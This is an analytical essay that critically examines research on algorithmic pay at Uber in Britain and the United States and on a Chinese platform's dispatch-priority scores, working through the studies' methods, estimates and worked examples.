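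British drivers now see a weekly take rate, which would reflect a change like this one if Uber calculates it from the week's total pay and total fares. But Uber excludes passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share, while the researchers did not, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Binns and colleagues think something like the two-trip example is happening. They calculated Uber's surplus, meaning what passengers pay for each hour of a driver's trips minus what the driver gets. It rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Since Uber's mean share had not changed, they looked at the distribution of shares and found that Uber kept a larger percentage of the fare on expensive trips.

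That explanation is plausible, but the 38% probably overstates the effect of upfront pricing. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and for part of it Uber was charging some drivers a 20% commission. Binns and colleagues say they adjusted hourly pay for inflation, but they do not say whether they adjusted the surplus. Retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second. If the surplus was not adjusted, inflation alone would have raised it from £8.47 to nearly £11.

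Reuben Binns made a stronger claim in the university's announcement: "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The audit does not establish this. The researchers sorted trips by Uber's share of the fare and found that where the share was larger, fares per minute were higher and drivers' pay per minute was lower, but sorting trips this way can create that pattern by itself.

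Suppose fares are either £10 or £20, pay is either £8 or £12, and all four combinations are equally common. The driver's share is lowest (40%) when a £20 fare goes with £8 of pay, and highest (120%) when a £10 fare goes with £12. Comparing those two groups makes it look as if higher fares mean lower pay, even though pay is unrelated to the fare. Grouping the trips by fare instead would show whether pay actually falls as fares rise. Still, drivers in this example get nothing extra when the passenger pays double, whereas under a fixed commission they would earn more.

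### The 114 drivers who stayed

An average across all drivers can shift simply because different people are driving, so the researchers picked out the 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07.

Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which looks wrong because £1.45 is less than £3.14. The most likely explanation is that the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation. Retail prices were about 9% higher in the second year, so a cash fall of 8% would be a real fall of 15% or 16%, slightly more than the 14% for all drivers. In that case, some of the 21 drivers whose pay rose in cash terms may also have had a real fall in pay.

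The researchers plotted drivers whose pay had gone up and drivers whose pay had gone down separately. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. The researchers treat this as growing inequality between drivers, but the groups were bound to diverge because they were defined by whether pay had risen or fallen. A fairer test would compare how widely pay was spread across all 114 drivers in each year.

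Hours worked and years of experience did not clearly distinguish the 21 winners from the other drivers. The winners tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. If Uber made lower offers to drivers who readily accept them, which it denies, one would expect the winners to have accepted fewer. The difference is weak evidence either way, though, because drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay, and drivers who get better offers have more reason to accept them.

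Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than those who had been there throughout. Uber may have been offering the newcomers more for the same trips to keep them, which would be individualized pay. But joining bonuses or working at busier times could also explain the difference.

### Can drivers relearn the pattern?

Experienced drivers know roughly what a trip will pay, and use that knowledge to decide when and where to work. The researchers tested whether this knowledge would still have been accurate after the change. They trained a linear regression, a simple statistical model, to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day, and then tested it on trips from a later year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means doing no better than guessing the average payment every time, and a negative score means doing worse than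 that.

| Trained on trips from | Tested on trips from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The model trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 data, and Binns and colleagues conclude that the change would have badly disrupted drivers who relied on old patterns. The model trained on 2023 data worked well on 2024 data, so the new system also has a pattern. The researchers accept that drivers may gradually learn it if Uber doesn't change the formula.

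The last row suggests that the disruption was smaller than the researchers believe. A model trained only on trips from 2019, more than three years before the change, predicted pay in 2024 almost as well as one trained on the new system. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023. These results contradict their statement that data from before 2022 consistently predicted the later years badly.

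A score of −54 is also too low to represent a driver's outdated intuition, because it means squared errors 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. A fault in the model or the data seems more likely. For example, one of the 60 variables may have changed meaning, as the fare column did in 2022.

The test also covers only part of what drivers complain about. It involves predicting what a trip will pay once its details are known, but a driver starting a shift does not know which trips will come or how long the waits between them will be.

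The scores are indirect evidence about individualized pay. When the researchers trained and tested the model on trips from the same year, it scored 0.86 in both 2022 and 2023, and 0.89 in 2024. If Uber had begun tailoring pay heavily to each driver, trip details should have explained less of the variation in pay than before, unless some of the 60 variables describe the driver. The variation the model does not explain could still include smaller differences between drivers. If trip payments typically vary by £10 around their average, a score of 0.89 leaves a typical error of about £3.30, so the model could miss a difference of a pound or two between drivers.

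### Volunteers, timing and Uber's reply

The 258 drivers come from a British workforce of about 100,000, and they all chose to sign up with a campaigning organization, which probably attracts drivers with a grievance. This self-selection affects a comparison over time less than a single average, because the same kind of driver appears in both years. But if drivers joined because their own pay had dropped, the sample would exaggerate the fall in pay.

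The audit also has no control group of similar drivers who stayed on the old system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of upfront pricing on pay or waiting from the effects of changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. London got the new system some months before other parts of the country, so comparing the regions might have helped. But Uber never published the dates for each region, and most of the drivers in the audit worked in London.

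An Uber spokesperson rejected the findings, saying "We do not recognise the figures in this report," according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company said that British drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, that trips were growing, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what Uber and the driver received. The rise in total earnings doesn't refute the audit, because the total can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

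The consultancy Oxera later produced an estimate close to the audit's. It calculated that real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 for affected British drivers and €7.15 for Dutch ones, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). The fall in Dutch drivers' pay makes a purely British explanation less likely. However, the organization suing Uber commissioned the work for its case, so it is not an independent check.

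Campaigners have also claimed more than the audit shows. Sharp cites it as evidence of a "variable and personalised take" and of drivers getting different pay for the same work. The audit shows only that Uber's cut varies from trip to trip. It covered 258 of 100,000 drivers over nine years, so the researchers would have found very few cases in which Uber offered the same trip to two of the sampled drivers.

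## Uber's 2022 change to algorithmic pay in the United States

During 2022, Uber stopped using the rate card to pay drivers in many US states but kept it in others, so researchers can compare how pay changed in the two groups of states. The British audit had no comparison group because upfront pricing reached the whole country within months.

In *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Jyotsana Kala, an economics doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, reports that Uber's 2022 change to algorithmic pay lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and widened the differences between drivers. It also cut passengers' fares and drivers' waiting times. Drivers who refused few offers lost the most. Kala sees this as consistent with Uber learning the lowest pay each driver would accept from their past responses and tailoring its offers accordingly.

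Those findings come from a public seminar abstract, which contains no figures. The figures below are provisional because they come from Kala (2026), a draft marked preliminary and not for citation.

### Comparing the states

Kala used records from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, an academic group that collects pay data from gig workers. The records cover 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers in 46 states between January 2021 and June 2025. On average, these drivers had joined Uber more than six years earlier and completed 130 trips a month, so they are more committed than most drivers. Their base pay, which excludes surges, bonuses and tips, averaged $16.22 a trip.

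By Kala's count, Uber switched six states to algorithmic pay in March 2022 and 25 more in September, while 15 kept the rate card. Kala uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in pay where Uber didn't switch from the change where it did. If pay per trip rose by $1 in the switching states and by $2 in the others, the estimated effect is a loss of $1, even though pay rose in both groups. This removes nationwide influences such as inflation, provided that pay in both groups would have moved together without the switch, as it roughly did beforehand. Kala also adjusts for each trip's distance, duration, location and hour, and for the individual driver.

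Uber did not publish dates for each state, so Kala relied on drivers' accounts of when the new system arrived. But Uber introduced the system city by city. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Upfront Pricing Makes a Move Into New Markets* (2022) lists Tampa in March, but Miami and Orlando in July. The Markup reported that Uber was already testing the system in Columbus, Ohio, about six months before March. Giving a whole state one date puts some trips in the wrong group, which usually makes a real effect look smaller.

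The choice of comparison states is a bigger worry. Washington, Colorado, California, Florida and Oregon supply three-quarters of the trips. No Washington city appears on The Rideshare Guy's lists, so that state is probably in the comparison group, and Seattle has legal minimum rates per mile and per minute that rise with inflation. If those minimums keep raising pay there, drivers in the switching group will seem to lose from the algorithm even if it has no effect on them. Average base pay was $17.39 in the comparison group and $11.51 in the switching group. The method can account for a constant gap like that, but not for pay that would have grown at different rates without the change.

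### How much pay fell

The table gives Kala's main estimates, with the range of values that each is roughly compatible with.

| Effect of the change, per trip | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay, average effect | −$0.76 | $0.63 | −$1.99 to +$0.47 |
| Base pay, driver who never refuses | −$1.27 | $0.68 | −$2.60 to +$0.06 |
| Difference for each extra 10 points of rejection rate | +$0.11 | $0.06 | −$0.01 to +$0.22 |
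| Passenger's fare | −$2.88 | $1.09 | −$5.02 to −$0.74 |
| Time between trips, driver who never refuses | −1.6 minutes | 0.7 minutes | −3.0 to −0.2 minutes |

The ranges for pay include zero, unlike those for fares and waits. Kala describes the fall in earnings as significant in the abstract, yet the range for the average effect runs from a loss of almost $2 a trip to a gain of almost 50 cents. A second method, designed for changes that reach different places at different times, gives an average loss of 69 cents.

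Kala gives other totals elsewhere in the draft. In the introduction, the loss is $1, or 6.3%, which the regression implies for a driver with the sample's average rejection rate of 26%. The results section presents $1.27 as the average loss, but that figure applies only to a driver with a rejection rate of zero. The figure in the conclusion is $2.41, which matches none of the estimates in the tables and may be left over from an earlier version.

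The second method also suggests that the loss was delayed. In the year of the change, the effect on pay was slightly positive, though not distinguishable from zero, and it turned negative afterwards. An Uber spokesman told The Markup in March 2022 that the company had seen no effect on earnings in cities with more than six months of upfront fares. That could have been true at the time, based on Kala's figures. The algorithm may have needed time to learn about individual drivers, but Uber could also have lowered everybody's pay gradually.

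Shorter waits may have made up for much of the loss. At the sample averages, a driver makes $16.22 from a 16-minute trip after a gap of about 17 minutes, or $29 an hour. If the pay falls by 76 cents and the gap by 1.6 minutes, the driver still makes $29 an hour. A driver who never refuses a trip, and so loses $1.27, would make $28 an hour with the same shorter gap. Both drivers would also burn more fuel, because they would fit more trips into the hour.

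The pay formula may not have shortened the waits, though. Uber's chief executive announced in *Only on Uber* (Khosrowshahi, 2022) that Trip Radar, which lets drivers pick from a list of nearby trips, would expand alongside upfront fares. Drivers who can choose a nearby trip may spend less time between passengers under any pay formula. Kala also counts all the time between trips, up to an hour, so the figure includes the drive to the pickup and any work for a rival app.

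### Lower offers or better choices?

Kala's argument that Uber individualizes pay rests mainly on drivers' rejection rates. Kala estimates that drivers who never refused an offer lost $1.27 a trip, those who refused a quarter of offers lost about $1, and those who refused half lost about 73 cents. In April 2023, Uber denied using acceptance rates this way (WFDD, 2023).

The same pattern could arise even if Uber made every driver identical offers. Suppose three trips cover the same distance in the same time, and each paid $12 under the rate card. The new formula offers $9, $11 and $13, perhaps because the destinations differ. A driver who accepts all three now averages $11 a trip, $1 less than before, while a driver who refuses the $9 trip still averages $12. Their average pay now differs, although the algorithm has used no information about either of them.

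Before 2022, drivers had little opportunity to do this, since most could not see the fare in advance and comparable trips paid about the same. Upfront pricing changed both. Drivers' ability to pick their trips therefore changed on the same day as Uber's ability to learn about drivers and use that in setting pay, although Kala argues that only Uber's ability changed in the switching states.

Kala lists drivers' own selection of offers among the possible causes of pay differences, and acknowledges that it is hard to isolate what Uber has learned without data on refused offers. Comparing pay before and after the 2022 change was supposed to get around this, since selection that was already happening would appear in both periods, but the comparison cannot remove selection that the change itself made possible.

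Kala also compared states where Uber dropped the rate card with states where it kept it. Each extra ten percentage points of rejection rate went with about 25 cents more per trip in the states that switched, but choosier drivers earned no more for comparable trips in the others. This makes it unlikely that choosier drivers are simply better drivers who would earn more under any system. The comparison can't show whether the gap comes from individualized offers or from selection, since both predict a gap only where Uber had dropped the rate card.

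Uber also deliberately changed which trips were worth taking. According to The Rideshare Guy, it moved pay from long trips to short ones, partly to stop drivers cherry-picking. Sam Vance, the Columbus driver who had complained about a $14 trip, hastily accepted another that turned out to be a five-hour round trip to Cleveland for $90. He said such a trip used to pay him at least $140. A driver who turned it down would appear in Kala's data to have lost less from the change. Kala's main regression adjusts for distance, but it uses one rate per mile for each state and year, so it cannot fully account for a new formula that treats long trips differently.

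The fare results point towards selection, meaning that choosy drivers hold out for expensive trips, which tend to pay more. After the change, passengers paid about 41 cents more for each additional ten percentage points in their driver's rejection rate. Kala concludes that Uber charges passengers more when it matches them with choosy drivers, so that it can pay those drivers more. Selection seems a simpler explanation, because passengers get the price before any driver accepts the trip. Uber could still factor a likely driver's habits into the quote, and Consumer Reports cites a March 2026 post in which the company wrote that prices may reflect how long a specific driver would take to arrive.

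After adjusting for trip, place and time, Kala also finds that pay differences between drivers widened after the change, but only in the switching states. Selection would also widen these differences, and so might the distance to the pickup. Engadget's *Uber starts showing more US drivers how much they will earn* lists pickup distance among the inputs to upfront fares, but Kala's regressions do not include it, so a driver who often accepts distant pickups would appear to receive better pay for the same work.

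Another difficulty is that each driver has only one rejection rate, covering their latest three months of driving, so nobody knows how choosy most of them were in 2021. This does not necessarily exaggerate Kala's result, because drivers whose offers got worse would probably start refusing more of them, which would make choosy drivers look worse off rather than better. Kala also estimated what the rates would have been without the change, using traits such as ratings, waiting time and multi-apping. The link with pay then became six times as strong, at 66 cents per ten points, but with a standard error of 40 cents. Kala describes this as a weakening due to measurement error, although the estimate went up.

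In a separate check using New York City records from April 2022, Kala assumes that trips with long passenger waits went to drivers with low limits, and finds that these trips paid less than others of the same length. But a passenger may wait a long time because the driver is far away. The records also don't identify drivers, so they cannot show whether Uber paid any of them according to their history.

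The most useful missing data are the offers that drivers refused. With a log of every offer, a researcher could compare what Uber offered selective drivers and drivers who accept nearly everything, for similar trips at the same time and pickup distance. If the offers matched and only the accepted trips differed, selection would explain the gap. If the less selective drivers got lower offers, that would be strong evidence of individualized pay. Trip Radar could allow an even closer comparison because it shows the same trip to several drivers at once. Rejection rates from before 2022 would also help, since the change could not have affected them.

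Kala's existing data would allow a smaller test. Twenty-five of the drivers accepted every trip Uber sent, at least in their last three months, so they could not have improved their pay by refusing. If pay for comparable trips still varied more between these drivers in the switching states than in the other states, refusals would not explain the difference. With only 25 drivers the result would be rough, and pickup distance would still matter.

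Even on Kala's interpretation, the individualized part of the loss is modest. The difference in pay between a driver who never rejects a trip and one with the average rejection rate is 28 cents on a $16 trip. Most of the estimated loss affects drivers regardless of how often they reject trips.

### Refusing in order to bluff

Kala also models how a platform might learn from refusals. The model drops the earlier five-driver example's assumption that drivers accept any offer at or above their limit, so a driver may turn down such an offer to appear more expensive.

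The platform and a driver meet twice. Each time, a passenger pays *P* = $20, the platform makes one offer, and the driver accepts or refuses. The driver's reservation wage is either $8 or $14. The platform doesn't know which, but it knows what share of drivers have the lower one. Both sides value a dollar in the second round at 90 cents in the first, a discount factor of 0.9.

The platform can offer $14 both times, in which case every driver accepts and it learns nothing about their limits. Alternatively, it can screen drivers by making a first offer that only those with low limits will accept. The next time, it offers $8 to the drivers who accepted and $14 to those who refused.

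A low-limit driver who sees this coming has a reason to bluff. Refusing the first offer brings $14 in the second round, which is $6 above the driver's limit and worth $5.40 in first-round money. Accepting brings nothing above the limit in the second round. The first offer must therefore make up the difference:

*w*₁ − 8 = 0.9 × (14 − 8), so *w*₁ = $13.40

The platform pays low-limit drivers $13.40 and then $8. It makes $6.60 on each of them in the first round and $12 in the second, for a discounted total of $17.40. Drivers with the high limit refuse the first offer and work only in the second round, for a discounted profit of $5.40. If the platform had offered $14 both times, it would have made $11.40 on every driver. With *g* as the share of low-limit drivers, screening pays when:

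17.40*g* + 5.40(1 − *g*) > 11.40, or *g* > 50%

Kala's general formula gives the same threshold: (*P* − 14)/(*P* − 8) = 6/12.

Drivers who do not look ahead are cheaper to sort. A low-limit driver of this kind accepts $8 in the first round and gets $8 again in the second, so the platform makes $22.80. Screening then pays once low-limit drivers exceed 6/17.4, or about 34.5%. (The draft prints this threshold without the discount factor, which would make it 33.3%.)

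Kala concludes that drivers can "fight back against the algorithm" by refusing some good offers early. In the model, this is true of drivers whom the platform is trying to sort. The comparison looks different with a rate card included. Suppose 60% of drivers have the low limit:

| Pay system | First offer | Second offer | Low-limit driver's surplus | Platform's profit per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
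| Rate card fixed at $8 | $8 | $8 | $0 | $13.68 |
| $14 both times | $14 | $14 | $11.40 | $11.40 |
| Screening, drivers look ahead | $13.40 | $8 or $14 | $5.40 | $12.60 |
| Screening, drivers do not look ahead | $8 | $8 or $14 | $0 | $15.84 |

A binding rate card commits the platform to ignore what drivers reveal by accepting or declining offers, so drivers gain nothing by declining offers they would otherwise accept. In this example, if all drivers consider how their answers affect future offers, the platform makes more by keeping the rate card than by using those answers to set pay. It has a reason to abandon the rate card only if enough drivers judge each offer without considering later ones.

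Low-limit drivers get at least $8 in every row of the table, so the model does not automatically predict a loss for drivers when a platform drops its rate card. The fall from $13.40 to $8 is between two algorithmic offers. The switch itself would cut pay only if the low-limit share were smaller. With a share of 40%, the platform's best rate card pays $14, and screening drivers who don't look ahead lets it cut low-limit drivers' pay to $8. This version comes closest to what Kala reports for 2022, but it requires that drivers do not bluff.

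Bluffing is also harder on a real platform, which can give a refused trip to another driver. The model has no other drivers, and a driver who refuses a trip loses only that trip. By Kala's estimates, the reward for refusing more trips may be small. A driver who completes 130 trips a month at a rejection rate of 26% receives about 176 offers. At 36%, the driver would need about 203 offers to complete the same number, and would refuse 27 more. An extra 11 cents a trip adds $14 a month, or roughly 50 cents per extra refusal. At $29 an hour, a driver who waits more than about a minute longer because of a refusal loses more than that.

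Whether a driver should bluff by refusing decent trips depends on which explanation of Kala's results is correct. If Uber tailors its offers to each driver, refusing a decent trip may improve later offers. If it makes every driver the same offers, a driver gains by refusing bad trips but loses money by refusing good ones. San Francisco Public Press quotes Len Sherman of Columbia Business School as writing that Uber now pays only "the minimum any driver will accept for each trip". A platform could do this without individualized pay, by showing every nearby driver the same low offer and raising it until somebody accepts. One driver's bluff would then achieve little, because the pay would depend on whichever driver would accept the least.

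### Fares in America and Britain

Sherman's own study, *How Uber Became a Cash-Generating Machine*, found that Uber's take rate rose from about 32% in 2022 to over 42% by the end of 2024. According to Consumer Reports, the rise began around September 2022, as Uber gradually charged passengers more and paid drivers less. The study received wide attention in June 2025, when The Guardian cited it in coverage of the company's opaque algorithms, according to Columbia Business School's *Uber's Dynamic Pricing* (2025).

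Those percentages come from 24,532 trips, all by one driver. So many trips make the averages precise for that driver, and a change in who was driving cannot have distorted them. But the driver worked in particular places at particular hours, and more trips by the same person would not show whether other drivers had the same experience. The data also don't show whether Uber raised its take rate for everyone or only for this driver.

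Consumer Reports has more recent evidence that Uber keeps a large share of fares. In spring 2026, it arranged for volunteers in Portland, Oregon, to ride with drivers from a local drivers' union, then compared the riders' and drivers' receipts. Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of fares. But all 12 in-person tests took place in Portland, which has its own fees and minimum pay rules.

Kala's estimates seem to show the opposite. If fares fell by $2.88 and drivers' pay by 76 cents, the driver's share of the average fare would have risen by roughly four percentage points. But Kala compares states that switched with states that didn't, while Sherman compares one driver's earlier and later trips. Suppose a typical fare starts at $20 everywhere, then rises to $22 where Uber switched and to $25 where it kept the rate card. A driver in a switching state would see fares rise by $2, but Kala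 would estimate a $3 fall.

This probably helps explain why Binns and colleagues found British passengers paying more after the change, while Kala found American passengers paying less. The British figures, like Sherman's, come from a before-and-after comparison, and both show fares rising. If legal pay floors were raising fares in some of Kala's comparison states, that would push the American estimate further towards a fall.

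Uber also changed different things in the two countries. American passengers already had algorithmic prices, and Uber had separated them from driver pay in 14 major markets by May 2017, according to *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers* (Morris, 2017). The 2022 change therefore mainly affected how Uber paid drivers. In Britain, Binns and colleagues report that Uber changed both passenger prices and driver pay in 2023, separating one from the other. British fares may have risen because of the new passenger pricing. If American fares rose for the same reason, most of that increase would have come before Kala's data begin in 2021.

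Kala argues that American fares fell because algorithmic pay attracted choosier drivers who had previously stayed away, and the larger supply of drivers brought prices down. The data do show new drivers with higher rejection rates joining after the change. But British drivers also reported an influx of newcomers, and their passengers paid more, so extra drivers do not guarantee cheaper rides.

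## A platform in Asia that varies assignments instead of rates

Arguments about Uber mostly concern what it pays for each trip. But a driver's hourly income also depends on how many trips they get, and a platform can vary that without changing its rates. One large Asian ride-hail company paid all drivers at the same rates but gave some of them priority when assigning passengers.

Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied this company, which they call Platform X, using records of every completed ride-hail trip in a city of about 11 million people in December 2018. The records came from the city's transport bureau, so these drivers, unlike those in the British audit, did not volunteer for the study. Platform X had more than 90% of the local market, and the analysis covers 40,104 of its drivers on the month's 21 working days. The figures below come from the February 2024 version.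 Chen (2026) lists a newer version for which a journal has requested revisions, so some numbers may change.

### How the score worked

Passengers paid a base fare of 10 CCY (the study's label for the local currency), plus 0.38 CCY a minute and 1.9 to 2.5 CCY a mile, depending on the hour. The average fare was 25 CCY, or about $4. Every driver got 79% of the fare.

Platform X typically sent each request to drivers within three kilometres and gave priority to those with higher scores. A driver's score was the total points earned over the past 30 days. Drivers earned points for the time they spent carrying passengers, and earned them faster at midday and at night. The app showed drivers the formula, their score and their rank, along with a message that a higher score meant higher priority. One driver's screen showed 236.6 points, "better than 66%" of drivers in the city.

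A driver who took a week off could lose about a quarter of their points and come back to longer waits, though at the same pay rates. Because priority was relative, nobody would move up the queue if every driver worked ten more hours at night.

The researchers did not have the actual scores, so they sorted drivers by schedule. They labelled a driver "high-performing" if he or she had worked at least two consecutive hours at the favoured times on at least eight of the 21 days. This does not measure quality of service, so "favoured" is a better word for these drivers and "flexible" for the rest. Favoured drivers made up 59% of drivers and averaged 159 hours in the month, compared with 26 for flexible drivers.

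| Average | Favoured drivers | Flexible drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fares per hour, before commission | 50.4 CCY | 46.5 CCY |
| Trips per hour | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| Fares per trip | 26.5 CCY | 26.4 CCY |
| Minutes per hour spent waiting | 18.6 | 20.4 |

The two groups made almost the same amount per trip, but favoured drivers got more trips. Chen and colleagues compared drivers working in the same hour and districts, and found that favoured drivers made about 3.8 CCY (8%) more per hour. They received 7% more orders and spent 10.5% less time waiting, and their passengers were slightly less likely to cancel. Over 159 hours, the difference comes to about 600 CCY ($95) before commission.

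Drivers' hourly pay depended more on when they worked than on how much they worked. A driver at the 75th percentile for total hours made less than 1% more per hour than one at the 25th. For the share of hours worked at favoured times, the gap between the same percentiles was 6.4%.

### Skill, speed and part-hours

Chen and colleagues tested whether full-time drivers earn more because they know where to wait, pick better trips or drive faster. Favoured and flexible drivers worked in much the same districts, and the earnings gap barely changed when the researchers compared drivers in the same square kilometre and quarter of an hour. Favoured drivers cancelled fewer orders than flexible ones, and Platform X made cancelling very difficult. They drove 0.5% faster, but this was worth at most 0.24 CCY an hour.

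These tests are fairly convincing, but part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted hours. They generally included any hour in which a driver worked at least ten minutes, and counted all time not spent on a trip or pickup as waiting. A driver who started at 8:40 would appear to have waited since 8:00. Any shift can begin and end with a partial hour like this. These hours make up more of a flexible driver's time, because flexible drivers averaged about five hours on the days they worked, compared with nine for favoured drivers. When the researchers kept only drivers who had also been active in the previous hour, which removes the first hour of each shift but not the last, the gap fell to 2.7 CCY, or less than 6%.

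A check using estimated scores also suggests a smaller gap. The researchers estimated scores from three weeks of trips and found that each point was associated with an extra 0.0149 CCY an hour in the following week. They multiplied this by the 249-point difference between the groups' monthly scores to get 3.72 CCY an hour, close to their main result. But the groups' three-week scores differed by only 125 points, which gives 1.86 CCY, or about 4%.

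Another method gives a larger gap, between 5.6 and 9.8 CCY. It uses changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' hometowns, which might push people into full-time driving for reasons unrelated to skill. But 37% of the drivers were locals with the same hometown weather, so the method partly compares locals with migrants, who may differ in other ways. The app told drivers that their score affected dispatch, so only the value of priority is in doubt, and it may have been closer to 4% than to 8%.

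### Why reward a whole schedule?

Chen and colleagues use a two-period example to show why a platform that needs more drivers at night might prefer to offer priority instead of paying more at night. In the version here, trips are in hundreds and money is in dollars.

In the easy hour, drivers have no better use for their time, so their reservation wage is zero. 500 passengers want a ride at a fare of $5. Drivers get half the fare, or $2.50, and far more than 500 of them want the work.

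In the hard hour, drivers have other things to do, and each extra dollar of pay brings out 100 more drivers. Passengers' demand is the same as before. If the fare were again $5, 500 passengers would want a ride but only 250 drivers would work for $2.50. The platform therefore charges $6.67 and pays drivers $3.33, so that 333 passengers want a ride and 333 drivers are willing to work.

Now suppose the platform gives drivers who work the hard hour priority for trips in the easy hour. An easy trip pays a driver $2.50 more than their reservation wage, so to get one they will accept up to $2.50 less than their reservation wage in the hard hour. A driver who would otherwise need $5 for a trip in the hard hour will now accept $2.50, and the platform can fill 500 rides at the lower fare.

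| | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| Trips in the easy hour | 500 | 500 |
| Trips in the hard hour | 333 | 500 |
| Pay per trip in the hard hour | $3.33 | $2.50 |
| Platform's income | $2,361 | $2,500 |
| Passengers' surplus | $1,806 | $2,500 |
| Worker surplus | $1,806 | $1,250 |

The reward costs the platform nothing, because it would have given the easy trips to somebody anyway. To attract 500 drivers to the hard hour through pay alone, the platform would have to pay them $5 each, the whole fare. In this example, passengers gain more than the platform, while drivers lose almost a third of their surplus. Drivers who can work only the easy hour get no trips.

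The researchers' estimates for the real city show a similar pattern. Without the score, the worst shortages of drivers would have been around midday and in the late afternoon, including at 1 and 2 p.m. But the pay gap between favoured and flexible drivers was also large from 5 to 8 a.m., so drivers received part of their reward for working at lunchtime through higher pay in the early morning.

Priority works as a reward only if the easy trips pay more than drivers' reservation wages, the least they would accept. A platform that knew every driver's reservation wage and could pay exactly that would have no surplus to offer. So priority suits a company that does not know those wages or has to pay a set rate. Platform X also applied one formula to all drivers and let them sort themselves by the schedules they chose. This differs from guessing how little a particular driver will accept, although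 in both cases a driver's record affects what they earn.

In *Driving the Drivers*, discussion slides named after the study, Buchholz (2024) points out that giving one group more trips is equivalent, in the researchers' model, to paying it a higher rate. Platform X could have produced the same hourly gap by giving everyone equal priority and paying favoured drivers about 8% more per trip, which would clearly be individualized pay under the definition used here. It instead paid everyone the same for the same job and individualized their hourly pay through dispatch. A law that covers rates but not dispatch, such as Colorado's disclosure law or its vetoed ban, would leave that gap in place.

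### What happens when the score is removed

To estimate who benefits from the system, Chen and colleagues simulated the city with random assignment among nearby drivers instead of priority. Drivers in their model first choose whether to commit to two consecutive favoured hours that day. They then decide hour by hour whether to work by comparing their pay with a reservation wage, which averages about 25 CCY in the morning and 68 late at night. Starting work also has a one-off cost equivalent to 124 CCY, which explains why drivers work in long blocks.

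| Effect of removing the score | Fares held fixed | Platform resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Passengers' surplus | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Drivers' surplus | +0.14% | +0.49% |
| Total surplus | −7.16% | −0.64% |
| Drivers who stay on favoured schedules | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Drivers already on flexible schedules | +0.69% | +0.99% |
| Drivers who switch to flexible schedules | +3.51% | +3.81% |

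With fares fixed, fewer drivers turn out and some passengers cannot get a ride. A real platform would change its fares in response, so the second column is more realistic. There, fares rise by 7.79% on average, and most of the loss disappears. The researchers' text gives the remaining loss of surplus as 1.42%, but in their results that is the loss for the platform and passengers, while the loss in total surplus is 0.64%.

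Drivers gain 0.49% overall, and about 10% of them switch to flexible schedules. The gain is a small percentage partly because the model's "driver surplus" is the value of a driver's whole day, including the hours spent doing something else. At the average reservation wage of 49 CCY an hour, 24 hours are worth almost 1,200 CCY, so the gain is about 6 CCY, or $1, a day. The gain would be a larger percentage of worker surplus as defined earlier, which counts only pay above the reservation wage.

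The researchers conclude that young, male and local drivers are more likely to gain from removing the score, while older drivers and migrants are more likely to lose. The evidence is clearest for migrants, who made up 69% of favoured drivers but 53% of flexible ones. The overall effect on women is ambiguous. Women on favoured schedules are more likely to lose, but women were also more likely than men to have flexible schedules, and drivers with those schedules gain.

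The evidence on age and sex is thin. The model groups drivers by when they prefer to work, and the researchers infer who is in each group from the hours that different people drove. The "older" group is daytime drivers, whose average age is 38.3, compared with 37.4 for flexible drivers. Only 2.7% of all drivers were women. Once fares adjust, the worst-affected group loses 0.02%.

The results for passengers depend heavily on the model's assumption that a 1% increase in fares always reduces demand by the same percentage. This makes passengers' surplus a fixed multiple of revenue, so the first two rows of the table are identical and the loss to passengers isn't a separate finding.

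The researchers estimate that percentage at 1.19, with a standard error of 0.55, so it could easily be below 1. Below 1, the model breaks down, because passengers' surplus becomes infinite and the platform can always make more money by raising fares. A simpler estimate in the same study was 0.77, and the researchers cite a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for Uber. They tested how their results would change with higher values, but not with lower ones.

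The model also fixes the platform's commission at 20%, so the only way to pay drivers more at night is to charge passengers more at night. A company that sets fares and pay separately, as Uber does, could fund the increase from its own share. The predicted rise in fares is therefore less relevant to platforms with upfront pricing.

### The price of choosing your hours

Drivers on Platform X could still work whenever they liked, but some choices led to fewer trips later. Flexibility is a large part of what makes gig work attractive. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017), a separate study led by a different Chen, estimated that Uber drivers get more than twice the surplus they would under less flexible arrangements. A platform that gives drivers fewer trips when they use that flexibility can take back some of the surplus without cutting its rates.

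It is unclear whether Platform X still uses this score. Chen and colleagues do not name the company, but they write in an appendix that it has more than 90% of mainland China's ride-hail market, which points to DiDi. In 2026, DiDi was still using drivers' records to decide who could receive some orders. 杨's report on the company's quarterly results, *滴滴单量稳步提升 二季度订单同比增长13.2%* (2026), describes a premium service open only to drivers with roomy cars and no upheld complaints of certain kinds in the past 30 days. By November it had reached 60 cities, and drivers who joined were earning an average of 500 yuan more a month, according to company figures in 第一财经's *新增7成高价值订单正在改变司机收入* (2026). But this service selects drivers by car and conduct rather than hours, and the extra income may partly reflect higher fares.

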